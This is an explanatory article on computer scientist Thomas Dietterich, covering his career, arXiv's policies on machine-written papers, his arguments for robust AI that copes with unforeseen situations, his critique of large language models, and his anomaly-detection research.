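# Tom Dietterich on robust AI and existential risk

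## Dietterich's career and his place in the debate over AI risk

Thomas G. Dietterich, an emeritus professor of computer science at Oregon State University, is a pioneer of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. He expects AI to do harm mainly by failing in situations its designers did not foresee, where it does something wrong or dangerous. Other researchers are more afraid of AI that pursues the wrong goal extremely well, perhaps to the point of ending humanity.

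Dietterich's side of this disagreement rests on robustness, a system's ability to stay safe and useful despite errors in its model of the world, its goals or its inputs, or mistakes by its operators. A self-driving car's software may be unable to predict whether a pedestrian at a crossing will step off the kerb, but it has a variable for that event, so it can assign a probability and slow the car accordingly. The pedestrian's next move is a known unknown, an uncertain aspect of the world that the system represents explicitly and can reason about. If a piano has fallen off a lorry and the software's model does not include pianos in roads, the piano is an unknown unknown, something the model leaves out altogether. Calculating more carefully with the same model does not help, and the software may well mistake the piano for something familiar and drive on.

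The other side talks about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophe from which humanity recovers does not count, however terrible. Arguments that AI poses such a risk usually involve a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Many also involve an intelligence explosion, a supposed runaway process in which an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to design a better system, which designs a still better one, and so on until people can no longer understand or correct the result.

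The two positions partly overlap. A robust system is supposed to survive errors, including a wrong goal, so misdirected AI falls within Dietterich's own subject. He has called for research on how people might lose control of AI systems, but he doubts the further scenario in which a superintelligence ends humanity.

### From Stanford to Oregon State

Dietterich was born in Massachusetts in 1954. He studied mathematics at Oberlin College in Ohio, took a master's degree at the University of Illinois and finished a doctorate at Stanford in 1984. He joined Oregon State in 1985, became a Distinguished Professor there in 2013 and retired in 2016. He also spent two years in the early 1990s as a senior scientist at Arris Pharmaceutical, a drug company near San Francisco, and later co-founded three software companies, including BigML, which sells machine learning as an online service.

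Dietterich's best-known technical results come from the decades before AI safety was an established field. Error-correcting output codes let a program choose among many categories. The method gives each category a string of ones and zeros, trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each position, and picks the category whose string is closest to the classifiers' combined answer. The multiple-instance problem arises when a label applies to a group of examples and nobody knows which example is responsible for it. For instance, a chemist may know that a drug molecule binds to its target but not which of the molecule's many possible shapes does so. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward, and MAXQ is a hierarchical form of it that splits a large task into subtasks. The value of choosing a subtask is the reward expected while carrying it out plus the reward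 expected from finishing the larger task afterwards.

Later, Dietterich worked with George Trimponias on separating the rewards an agent can influence from those it cannot. For example, an agent that controls traffic lights may be rewarded for short queues, but queues also depend on the rush hour, which the agent cannot change and which adds noise to the reward it learns from.

Dietterich does not present this work as safety research in retrospect. His research biography, Oregon State University's *Thomas G. Dietterich*, describes output codes as a method for learning over many categories, and the multiple-instance work as a tool with uses in drug development. His home page, also titled *Thomas G. Dietterich*, reports "dramatic speedups" from identifying and removing the variables an agent cannot control, which concerns learning speed rather than safety.

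He ties reliability to a different group of projects: methods for noticing when an input lies outside the training data, safe reinforcement learning, advance statistical guarantees of performance, and ways of detecting failed sensors in environmental networks, a problem that came out of his long involvement with ecology. Dietterich singles out self-driving cars, AI control of the power grid and autonomous weapons as applications where lives depend on the system's decisions, and argues that people need to be confident such a system will behave correctly before they deploy it. Funding for the work on unusual inputs came from the US defence research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the technology company Huawei. It also came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for its concern with existential risk, so the two camps were never sharply divided by institution either.

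### Journals, societies and open access

Dietterich also spent much of his career building journals, conferences and organizations for machine learning researchers. He was executive editor of the journal *Machine Learning* from 1992 to 1998, and in 2000 he co-founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which is free to read online. He ran the technical programme of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in 2000 and chaired the whole conference in 2001. He was also the founding president of the International Machine Learning Society.

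From 2014 to 2016, Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. Press interest in the dangers of AI was rising fast in those years, and outlets from National Public Radio to *The Wall Street Journal* asked him for an academic's view. As president, he spoke for the profession as well as for himself. His presidential address, published in 2017, was on the problem of robust AI.

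In 2018 Dietterich returned to the issue of open access to research. Springer Nature had announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that would charge for access, and he organised a public statement whose signatories promised not to submit to, review for or edit it. More than 3,000 researchers signed. They argued that machine learning already had good free journals and conferences, so a new closed-access journal would be a step backwards. The journal launched anyway in January 2019.

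### arXiv and machine-written papers

arXiv is the free outlet that machine learning researchers use most, and they post papers there before (or without) peer review. Volunteer moderators with expertise in each subject check that a submission fits its category and meets a basic scholarly standard, a much lighter test than journal review. Dietterich has moderated arXiv's machine learning category since 2007 and chairs its computer science section. He also chairs its editorial advisory council, according to Gault (2026), writing for the technology news site 404 Media. These roles have put him in the middle of an argument about how large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are affecting scientific publishing.

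On October 31, 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, to pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). In a press release quoted by 404 Media, arXiv said that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write", that the section was receiving hundreds of reviews every month, and that many of those were little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv also said it was enforcing an old rule more than making a new one, since moderators had always accepted reviews only at their discretion, when the topic was of interest and the author was known.

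The notice gave no figures, and two computer scientists, Elazar and Antoniak (2026), tried to find some in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*. They used a language model to sort arXiv papers into reviews (including position papers) and everything else, then ran two existing detectors of machine-written text over the titles and abstracts. Pangram, a commercial product, judges each paper separately, while Alpha estimates the machine-written share of a whole collection from its adjectives. Among reviews from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Pangram flagged none, but Alpha wrongly flagged 13.1%, so the researchers corrected Alpha's later estimates downwards.

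Results from both detectors supported arXiv on the narrow point that reviews are more likely to be machine-written. In computer science in 2025, Pangram flagged 43.3% of reviews and 23.3% of other papers, and Alpha's corrected figures were 28.2% and 18.9%. But there are far fewer reviews. Elazar and Antoniak estimated that 4,783 reviews were machine-written in 2025, compared with 26,801 other papers, almost six times as many. (Multiplying the percentages by their rounded totals of 12,000 reviews and 141,000 other papers gives about 5,200 and 33,000, which is still a ratio of about six.) They concluded that a ban on reviews makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time.

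The number of flagged abstracts probably overstates how many papers a machine wrote from start to finish, because some people may have asked a chatbot only to polish the abstract. When the researchers ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 57.9% of them again. Reviews did a little better than other papers.

A bigger difficulty is that the study covers papers arXiv posted, while moderators spend their time on papers people submit. Elazar and Antoniak asked for data on submissions and did not get it. If moderators were already rejecting large numbers of machine-written reviews before October 2025, the count leaves those out, and the burden could be well above what the study found. arXiv has not published the numbers needed to settle this. The rule also has a practical justification that does not depend on the ratio, because a moderator can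 check for proof of peer review in a minute but has to read a survey to judge whether it has any substance.

The harm from the rule is easier to see, and it falls heavily on fields that argue and synthesise but hardly at all on fields that run experiments. Reviews and position papers made up 49.2% of the papers sampled in the Computers and Society category but only 2.4% in Computer Vision. Among papers that a library database had labelled "safety research", the share was 59.7%.

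In May 2026 Dietterich announced an arXiv penalty that applies to papers of every kind. In posts on X reported by 404 Media, he wrote that authors are responsible for whatever an AI tool puts into their papers. Where there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check the output, he reasoned, readers cannot trust anything else in the paper. His examples were references to works that do not exist and stray remarks from the chatbot, such as an offer to make further changes to a summary. Offending authors are banned from arXiv for one year, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their work before arXiv will take it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described the threshold in similar terms to the CERN Courier (2026). arXiv permits authors to use AI tools if they disclose it and the research meets its standards, so authors who rely heavily on a language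 model but check its output carefully would not incur this penalty.

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three under consideration at once. Moderators could already restrict unusually prolific authors case by case. Boboris (2026) announced the cap on arXiv's behalf in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calling it a "stopgap" while arXiv develops better tools and practices. Monthly submissions had risen from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

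Boboris blamed AI tools for much of the increase, but Dietterich did not mention AI in the statement that Gault quotes. He thanked the volunteer moderators and said that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. He called this unfair to people who submit good papers, who can wait "days or weeks" as a result.

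Some supporters of open science do not accept that trade. The biologist Avasthi (2026) points out that rejected papers count towards the limit of two a month, and complains that how fast science enters the record now depends on how many hours volunteers can spare. In her view, AI tools let researchers honestly produce results much faster than before, and arXiv is reimposing a limit that technology had removed. She also sees the 2025 rule and the cap as steps by which champions of open science are accidentally building journals. The criticism is pointed because a co-founder of a free journal runs arXiv's computer science section. However, the cap delays a prolific author's third paper of the month without charging anyone to read it.

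Early figures do not show a fall in submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, the first month of the cap. If a few very prolific authors accounted for most of the growth, a limit of two papers each should have reduced the total, so the increase is probably spread across many more people. Dietterich complained more narrowly about the share of moderators' time spent on bad papers, and a monthly total cannot show whether that has changed.

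## His case for AI that copes with what its designers did not foresee

By 2016, companies and governments were preparing to use AI in cars, surgery, stock trading, power grids and weapons. Mistakes there can kill people or wreck infrastructure, far more damage than a badly chosen advertisement does. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, the published version of his 2016 presidential address to the AAAI, Dietterich (2017) argued that the technology was not yet robust enough for any of these uses. The danger is greater where AI acts too fast for people to check each decision, as in stock trading.

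Dietterich named five things a high-stakes system must withstand: mistakes by its operators, badly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in its model of the world, and aspects of the world that the model omits. His address deals with the last two. He was most interested in the omissions, because they would remain even if engineers solved the other four problems.

### Why every model is incomplete

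An incomplete model can't be fixed by adding everything it lacks, because the list of things to add never ends. For a car to start, it needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts, but there must also be no potato stuffed into the exhaust pipe. No engineer can write down every such condition, which AI researchers call the qualification problem. Nor can anyone list every consequence of an action, which is called the ramification problem.

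Dietterich also thought a complete model would be undesirable. In his rough summary of learning theory, the error rate is proportional to the complexity of the model divided by the amount of training data. With few examples, a simple model that leaves things out on purpose therefore predicts better than a detailed one. This argument has weakened since 2016, because developers now train on a large share of everything people have written, but the argument about the potato does not depend on the amount of data.

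Every AI system has to act on a model that is partly wrong and incomplete, and the usual method of choosing actions makes the problem worse. An optimiser searches for the plan that scores highest within the limits set by its model. That plan is often at one of those limits, where, as Dietterich pointed out, the model is most likely to be wrong. Suppose a van can carry 1,000 kilograms and the planning software lists every crate at 10 kilograms. The software loads 100 crates, and if one of them weighs 11 kilograms, the van is overloaded.

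Dietterich contrasted this with evolution, which keeps whatever survives. As a result, living things have a lot of redundancy, such as two copies of most genes and several chemical routes to the same vital molecule. Populations also spread out, so one drought does not kill every member.

### Eight ideas for robustness

The address is mainly an inventory of what AI researchers were already trying. Four of the ideas concern known unknowns:

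1. In robust optimisation, the planner looks for the plan that does best when an imaginary adversary can alter the numbers in the model.
2. Regularisation penalises complicated hypotheses during training, which discourages a program from simply memorising its examples.
3. With a risk-sensitive objective, the planner tries to make the bad outcomes less bad, even if the average outcome suffers.
4. Robust inference means reasoning with a range of possible probabilities instead of one, or choosing the medical test most likely to give a diagnosis that later tests will not overturn.

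The other four concern unknown unknowns:

5. Detecting model failure means noticing that the model does not fit the situation before acting on it.
6. Causal models describe what brings about what, and they carry over to new settings better than correlations do, provided the same causes are at work there.
7. A portfolio contains several different methods, so that one can succeed where another fails.
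8. Expanding the model means adding knowledge, with the risk that each addition introduces an error that spreads through later reasoning.

Robust optimisation only works well if the adversary has limited power. Suppose that any crate in the van might weigh up to 12 kilograms. An adversary who can make every crate that heavy forces the planner down to 83 crates, which guards against a coincidence that will almost never happen. Dietterich's answer, which he took from existing work in operations research, is to give the adversary a total budget $B$:

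$$\max_x \; \min_{\delta} \; J(x,\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |\delta_i| \le B$$

Here $x$ is the plan, $\delta_i$ is the adversary's change to the $i$-th number in the model, and $J$ is the value of the result. The plan must also stay within its limits after the changes. If the adversary can add at most 40 kilograms across all the crates, the van can safely take 96 crates, since their 960 kilograms plus 40 is 1,000. Solving the problem for several values of $B$ shows how much less cargo the van can carry at each level of safety.

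The third idea involves the same adversary. A planner normally maximises the average result, which can hide the risk of disaster. In Dietterich's example, a conservation plan has a good expected result, but the species still goes extinct a quarter of the time. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. In his illustration, the worst 10% of outcomes average 3.06 under one plan and 3.94 under the plan that maximises CVaR, but the second plan gives up a significant share of the highest rewards.

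This kind of caution also protects against errors in the model's probabilities, and Chow and colleagues proved exactly how much in 2015. They considered an adversary who can multiply the probability of each event, as long as the probabilities still add up to one and no complete course of events becomes more than $\eta$ times as likely as the model says. The limit $\eta$ is the adversary's budget. With a budget of 10, the most harmful choice is to make the worst tenth of outcomes ten times as likely. Their total probability is then one, so no other outcome can happen. The average result is therefore the average of the worst tenth, which is the CVaR at 10%. A planner who maximises CVaR at 10% therefore also chooses the best plan against an adversary with a budget of 10. In general, a budget of $\eta$ corresponds to the worst $1/\eta$ of outcomes.

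However, an adversary who can only multiply probabilities has no effect on an event that the model leaves out, because ten times zero is still zero. CVaR would make a self-driving car more careful about a pedestrian who might step off the kerb, but it offers no guarantee about events missing from the car's model, such as the piano.

### Several ways to do the same thing

Dietterich's example of a portfolio was SATzilla, a program that solves satisfiability problems. Solving one means determining whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a long list of conditions, and a method that is quick on one problem can fail on another. SATzilla first runs two solvers for a few seconds each. If both fail, it measures 48 features of the problem, such as the ratio of conditions to variables, and a classifier picks one of seven solvers to run for the remaining time. On a benchmark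 of 1,490 problems with a limit of 20 minutes each, SATzilla solved 92%, while the best single solver solved 80%.

This is good evidence that using a variety of methods helps, but weaker evidence that it helps with unknown unknowns. A satisfiability solver can check that its answer is right, and that check determines when to stop and when to switch to another method. Dietterich acknowledged that groups of machine learning models have no such check. The problems were also all of a familiar type, with nothing comparable to a piano in the road.

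He wanted to extend the approach from algorithms to knowledge. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, used to say that people don't really understand a thing if they understand it only one way. An arch is two upright blocks with a third on top, and it is also something that makes a child change hands when pushing a toy car through it. Someone with both ideas can recognise a strange arch that fits only one of them. Dietterich contrasted this kind of understanding with a program that had captioned a photograph "a black and white cat is sitting on a chair." The program had no information about the cat's owner, who would want the chair back, so it could not predict that the cat would soon be somewhere else. He wrote that existing systems failed mainly because they had "a model of almost nothing."

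### Which organisations should use high-stakes AI

Even when an AI system is powerful, people decide what goals to give it and when to trust it. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, a short article published in a journal in 2019, Dietterich (2018) asked what those people have to be like.

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the pessimistic answer in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in a sufficiently complex system with enough feedback loops. Small failures combine in ways nobody predicted, and where each step quickly sets off the next, nobody has time to step in.

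Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues responded by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Examples include nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the power grid. People who work in these organisations assume the system can fail in ways they have never seen. They investigate near misses and treat a long period without trouble as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough. They collect several interpretations of any odd event, and a small group watches the whole system at all times. Teams practise improvising, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

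Perrow saw a dilemma in systems that are both complex and fast-moving, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, while speed requires strict central control. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide to AI accidents, explains that high-reliability organisations manage both by making decisions locally while keeping policy and culture highly centralised. Their good record does not refute Perrow, since it shows that disasters are rare, not impossible. But how often disasters happen matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to deploy a technology.

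Dietterich concluded that people should deploy AI only in organisations that maintain high reliability. He used face recognition as his example. At 15 public events, the South Wales Police system led officers to 234 people with outstanding warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of its alerts were wrong. He thought a police force could cope with that if staff checked every alert and kept the list of warrants accurate. But an officer with a body camera has no time to check an alert when facing someone who may be armed, and Dietterich could not imagine an organisation that would make the technology safe there. Both uses could produce the same number of errors, so accuracy figures alone are not enough to judge whether a use is acceptable.

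He also wanted AI systems to monitor the people around them for overconfidence, complacency and inattention, and to have the power to halt operations. This is the least developed part of the proposal. Stopping is safe for a face-recognition search but perhaps not for a half-finished operation, and a system that misjudges its team could cause the accident it is meant to prevent. In his undated lecture slides, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich proposed that the system switch to a safe backup plan when teamwork breaks down, but this helps only where such a plan exists.

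The slides also grade the field on four skills of a high-reliability organisation:

| Skill | AI alone | AI with a human team |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the situation | A | C |
| Detecting anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explaining them | D | D |
| Improvising solutions | F | D |

People improve the last grade but lower the first two, which Dietterich attributed partly to poor interfaces and communication. Before the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel, its crew thought one slider controlled both engines. It controlled only one, and the ship turned into the other vessel's path.

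Researchers with different concerns have since taken up these ideas. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda about human extinction, cites Dietterich's article when it recommends learning from institutions with good safety records. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system in which several language model outputs vote on each step of a task, and presents this vote as a form of "deference to expertise." The vote captures little of Dietterich's idea. It removes random errors, but models with similar training can share a mistake and outvote the correct answer. Dietterich had asked for diverse models to avoid this, and for people with the relevant knowledge to make the final decision.

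### The trouble with language models

Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice at home has no organisation to check the answer. In *The Many Flavors of Artificial Intelligence & Understanding Large Language Models*, a talk for the general public given in 2024 or later, Dietterich told listeners never to trust a language model's output and to check the linked web pages for anything important.

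He had been explaining why since 2023, in a talk titled "What's wrong with LLMs and what we should be building instead", which the website AIhub posted that July. In the slides for a later version, *What's Wrong with Large Language Models* (Dietterich, 2024), he wrote that language models are the first AI systems with broad knowledge, which goes a long way towards filling the gap he had complained about in 2017. But he also wrote that they contradict themselves, make things up, are expensive to retrain when facts change, cannot easily show where an answer came from, and plan badly.

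Dietterich attributed many of these faults to the fact that a language model is a statistical model of a knowledge base, not a knowledge base itself. His example was a table of four business executives, three of whom work in California and one in Oregon. A database asked where Karen Lynch works returns "unknown", because she is not in the table. A statistical model of the same table returns California with 75% probability and Oregon with 25%. The correct answer is Rhode Island. The statistical model treats an unknown unknown as a known unknown, much as the car's software might mistake the piano for something familiar.

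He thought the industry's fixes did not remove this cause. One fix is retrieval, in which the system looks up documents and writes its answer from them. Retrieval makes facts easier to update and reduces fabrication, but Dietterich cited a 2023 study of AI search engines in which the documents did not fully support 48.5% of the generated sentences. Another is training on human ratings of the model's answers. This reduces offensive output but damages calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

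His alternative is a modular system with separate parts for language, factual knowledge, memory of past events, planning and self-monitoring. The facts would go into a knowledge graph, a network of statements such as "this television station belongs to that company". To answer a question, the language part would update a record of the conversation and each side's goals, retrieve the relevant facts from the graph, and put them into words. An editor could correct a fact in the graph without retraining anything, and it would be clear when a fact was missing. Dietterich wanted language models to help build the graph by reading documents, as an older program, NELL, had done with simpler tools from 2010 to 2018.

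RBCDSAI's abstract of the talk, *What's wrong with Large Language Models*, states the belief that this design "can address all of the shortcomings" of language models. The slides, however, list planning failures and non-linguistic knowledge as unaddressed. They also note that a knowledge graph presupposes a single true account of the world, when people disagree and evidence is often inconclusive. General rules and continuous processes, such as water filling a container, are also hard to express as links between facts. The promise of "no hallucinations" is also too strong because a language model that fills the graph can fill it with mistakes. Dietterich himself warned in 2017 that expanding a model carries this danger.

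### Dietterich and Gary Marcus

The modular proposal brought Dietterich closer to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. In January 2018 Marcus argued in a paper that deep learning needs too much data, is hard to inspect and fails on cases outside its training data. Dietterich answered with ten tweets, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). He called the paper disappointing and pointed to machine translation, which he said worked better than anything ever produced by "good old-fashioned AI", which is built from explicit symbols and rules. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied that Dietterich was "exactly right".

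Much of the quarrel was about credit for what deep learning had achieved. In the first tweet, reproduced in TNW's *That's not how any of this works*, Dietterich complained that Marcus barely addressed those achievements. He had less reason to dispute the point about unfamiliar data, since his own address had treated failure outside the training data as a central problem for the field. Both men were also part of a 2019 debate about whether machines understand anything. According to TWIML's *What Does it Mean for a Machine to “Understand”?* (2019), the notes to a podcast interview, Dietterich was willing to count even very narrow abilities as understanding.

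By 2024 Dietterich was recommending knowledge graphs, planners and formal reasoning, all from the tradition he had compared unfavourably with deep learning. But he still wanted a neural network to handle language, and he wanted to train it together with the graph. Marcus favours a similar combination, which he calls neurosymbolic AI. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* includes among its evidence a 2025 Apple paper in which language models solved a disk-moving puzzle with a few disks but failed with more.

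### The evidence behind the critique

The example of the missing executive implies that a language model will fill a gap in its knowledge with something plausible. Dietterich described a real case in his talk for the general public. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT how many grazing animals lived in South America before Columbus, and it answered with an estimate of the human population. He suspected it did this because people ask about the human population much more often.

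The higher figures support Dietterich, because guessing remains a serious fault in leading products more than three years after his talk. The lowest figure, 4%, counts against his diagnosis. If guessing followed directly from being a statistical model, no language model would guess so rarely, so the way developers train a model probably matters a good deal. But Google may have added a component that resembles his proposal, and developers publish little about how their systems work. A low rate also does not mean that a model gets more questions right, since a model that declined to answer anything would have a guessing rate of zero.

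His complaint about self-contradiction has held up in a milder form. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, all derived from questions that some model had previously got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, they averaged 86%. A system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would also get five answers in a row right about 86% of the time. Occasional slips could therefore explain the drop without any deep incoherence in the models, but they are still a problem for a hospital that relies on the same system all day.

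## Detecting inputs a system was never trained on

Dietterich's own work on unknown unknowns is mostly about detecting model failure before it does damage, and his standard example is a project on stream insects. The US Environmental Protection Agency monitors the health of freshwater streams by surveying their stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies every year. An expert has to identify each specimen at least to its genus, which is slow, so Dietterich's group at Oregon State trained a vision system to identify 54 groups of insects from photographs. In *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, Dietterich (2021) put its accuracy on those groups at about 90%.

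The nets that catch the insects also catch leaves, twigs, worms and species outside the 54 groups. The classifier had learned to divide all possible images into 54 regions, one per group, so it classified every twig as an insect. This is the open category problem, the task of classifying inputs when some belong to classes absent from training. In his presidential address, Dietterich described an attempt to fix it by rejecting any image on which the classifier had low confidence. At the cut-off where the two error rates were equal, the system rejected more than 20% of the known insects as new and accepted more than 20% of the new objects as known.

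More training data can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016), a progress report for the Future of Life Institute, describes tests of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. As its training set grew, the classifier became very confident that examples of new classes belonged to the classes it was trained on. A neural network trained on ordinary photographs made a similar mistake with pictures from the video game NetHack.

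Dietterich's group therefore turned to anomaly detection, which scores each input by how unlike the training data it is. The system rejects inputs that score above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. The group tested this on letters of the alphabet, training a detector on A and B and then showing it all 26. The detector did better than a method based on the classifier's confidence. But keeping missed alarms (new letters accepted as A or B) under 5% meant rejecting half of the real As and Bs.

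Dietterich has suggested that a self-driving car could respond to an anomaly by slowing down and pulling over. A car using that detector would pull over for half the familiar things it met. He also pointed out that braking can be dangerous, for instance on an icy road with other cars close behind.

### Broken sensors and real storms

The same group had worked for years on anomalous data in ecology, where the usual cause is a broken instrument. At the H.J. Andrews Experimental Forest in Oregon, people cleaned the temperature records by hand. Dereszynski and Dietterich (2007), in *Probabilistic Models for Anomaly Detection in Remote Sensor Data Streams*, combined a model of normal temperature changes with a general model of sensor faults. On historical data, the combined model identified bad readings about as well as a human expert. *Spatiotemporal models for data-anomaly detection in dynamic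 environmental monitoring campaigns*, by Dereszynski and Dietterich (2011), added the relationships between neighbouring sensors to the model, which could then estimate what a failed sensor should have read.

Dietterich later worked on quality control for TAHMO, a network of African weather stations. Dietterich and Tematelewo (2020), in *Toward automated quality control for hydro-meteorological weather station data*, explained that poor weather data leaves farmers without crop insurance. A NeurIPS talk abstract (2019) puts the network at more than 500 stations and describes three layers of checking. Anomaly detectors flag odd readings, a diagnostic model infers which sensor has probably failed, and a comparison across stations looks for extreme weather. The last layer is meant to keep technicians from driving out to repair a working rain gauge when a violent storm caused the odd readings.

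### Isolation forests

For most of its later experiments, the group used the isolation forest, a detector that Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced in 2008. It relies on unusual items being easy to separate from the rest. The program picks a measurement at random, picks a random cut-off between its lowest and highest values, and splits the data there. It keeps splitting each part in the same way until every item is alone, and these splits form a tree. The program builds many trees and scores each item by the average number of splits needed to isolate it, with fewer splits indicating a more unusual item.

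Suppose 99 insects are between 8 and 12 millimetres long and one is 40. A random cut between 8 and 40 has a seven in eight chance of falling between 12 and 40, so a single cut usually isolates the long insect. Isolating a 10-millimetre insect takes many more cuts.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015), Emmott, Das and colleagues compared the isolation forest with seven other detectors. Dietterich and his Oregon State colleagues Alan Fern and Weng-Keen Wong were co-authors. The researchers took 19 public datasets and treated some of the classes in each as anomalies. They then varied how common the anomalies were, how hard they were to tell from normal items, how tightly they clustered, and how many irrelevant measurements the data contained. This produced 25,685 test problems and 205,480 results.

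They measured performance by the chance that a detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal item, so guessing gets 0.5. On about 41% of the problems, no detector clearly beat guessing. On the rest, the isolation forest did best, with an average of about 0.75, and the worst method got about 0.54. The ranking changed with the number of irrelevant measurements in the data. With none, a method that estimates how densely packed the data are around each item scored about 0.81, compared with the forest's 0.79. With many, the forest scored 0.69 and the density method 0.63.

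The choice of detector affected the scores much less than the choice of dataset. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the scores from the source dataset, the detector and the four properties they had varied, and it explained 50% of the variation. Leaving out the detector reduced this to 45%, while leaving out the dataset reduced it to 26%. The isolation forest did only about 11% better than a trivial detector that measures how far an item is from the average of all the data.

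Emmott and colleagues showed that they could change which detector ranked first just by keeping only four of their 19 source datasets. This is a good reason to distrust a new detector that wins on a handful of datasets. Their results cover tables of numbers with at most 200 columns, though, so they provide little evidence about photographs.

### Learning from an analyst's answers

Even a perfect detector of unusual items would waste an analyst's time, because many unusual items are of no interest. A computer's password file has an unusual pattern of access, for example, but a security analyst knows why. In *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (2016), Das, Wong and colleagues had the analyst teach the detector which items matter. The program shows the analyst the top-ranked item, the analyst answers "anomaly" or "normal", and the program adjusts its ranking before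 showing the next one.

*Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*, by Das, Wong and colleagues (2017), applied this method to isolation forests. Every point where a tree splits or ends gets a weight, and an item's score is built from the weights along its path. The weights start out equal. After each answer, the program changes the weights, but not the trees, so that confirmed anomalies score above a cut-off near the top of the ranking and confirmed normal items score below it. It penalizes weights that move far from their starting values.

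On eight datasets, with 60 or 100 questions each, feedback never hurt and usually helped significantly. The analyst sometimes found twice as many true anomalies as with the ordinary forest. In *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization*, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2018) replaced the adjustment step with a simpler one with a single setting to tune. On records of staged cyberattacks, this method found the malicious files and processes significantly sooner than a fixed ranking did.

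The 2017 experiments used a simulated analyst that was always right, but real analysts make mistakes. The method also learns partly by searching near anomalies it has already found. This helps find the rest of an attack in a large archive, but is less useful when a car encounters a type of object for the first time, such as a piano.

### A guarantee on missed alarms

An engineer using any of these methods still has to decide where to set the threshold. The obvious approach is to measure how many new items each threshold misses, but this seems to require a labelled collection of new items, and nobody can collect examples of everything unforeseen. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018), by Liu, Garrepalli, Dietterich, Fern, and Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley, presents a way to do this without the labels.

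The method needs two samples. The clean sample contains only familiar items. The mixed sample is unlabelled and contains an unknown selection of new items, but the engineer knows what share of it they make up. Call this share $a$. For any anomaly score $x$, let $F(x)$ be the fraction of items that score $x$ or less. The mixed sample is part familiar and part new, so

$$F_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-a)\,F_{\text{clean}}(x) + a\,F_{\text{new}}(x)$$

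and rearranging gives the fraction of new items that a threshold at $x$ would miss:

$$F_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{F_{\text{mix}}(x) - (1-a)\,F_{\text{clean}}(x)}{a}$$

Suppose the mixed sample has 1,000 items and $a = 0.1$, so 900 are familiar and 100 are new. At some threshold, 95% of the clean sample and 87.5% of the mixed sample score below the line. Then about 855 of the 900 familiar items are among the 875 mixed items below the line, and the other 20 must be new. Since 20 of the 100 new items are below the line, $F_{\text{new}}$ is 0.2. At this threshold, the system catches 80% of new items and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. This calculation doesn't require labels showing which items are new.

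The engineer chooses an acceptable miss rate $q$, and the program finds the highest threshold at which the estimated $F_{\text{new}}$ is no more than $q$. The guarantee on missed alarms holds however poor the detector is, but a poorer detector gives more false alarms.

With finite samples, both measured curves are slightly wrong. If each is off by at most $t$, then $F_{\text{new}}$ can be off by $t(2-a)/a$, because the formula divides by $a$. At $a = 0.01$, an error of one tenth of a percentage point in each curve can become an error of about 20 points in the miss rate. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, which leads to the bound that Liu and colleagues proved. The miss rate is at most $q + \varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if each sample contains $n$ items and

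$$n > \frac{1}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(\frac{2-a}{a}\right)^2$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05, this requires about 7,900 items per sample if half the mixed sample is new, 315,000 if a tenth is new, and 35 million if a hundredth is new.

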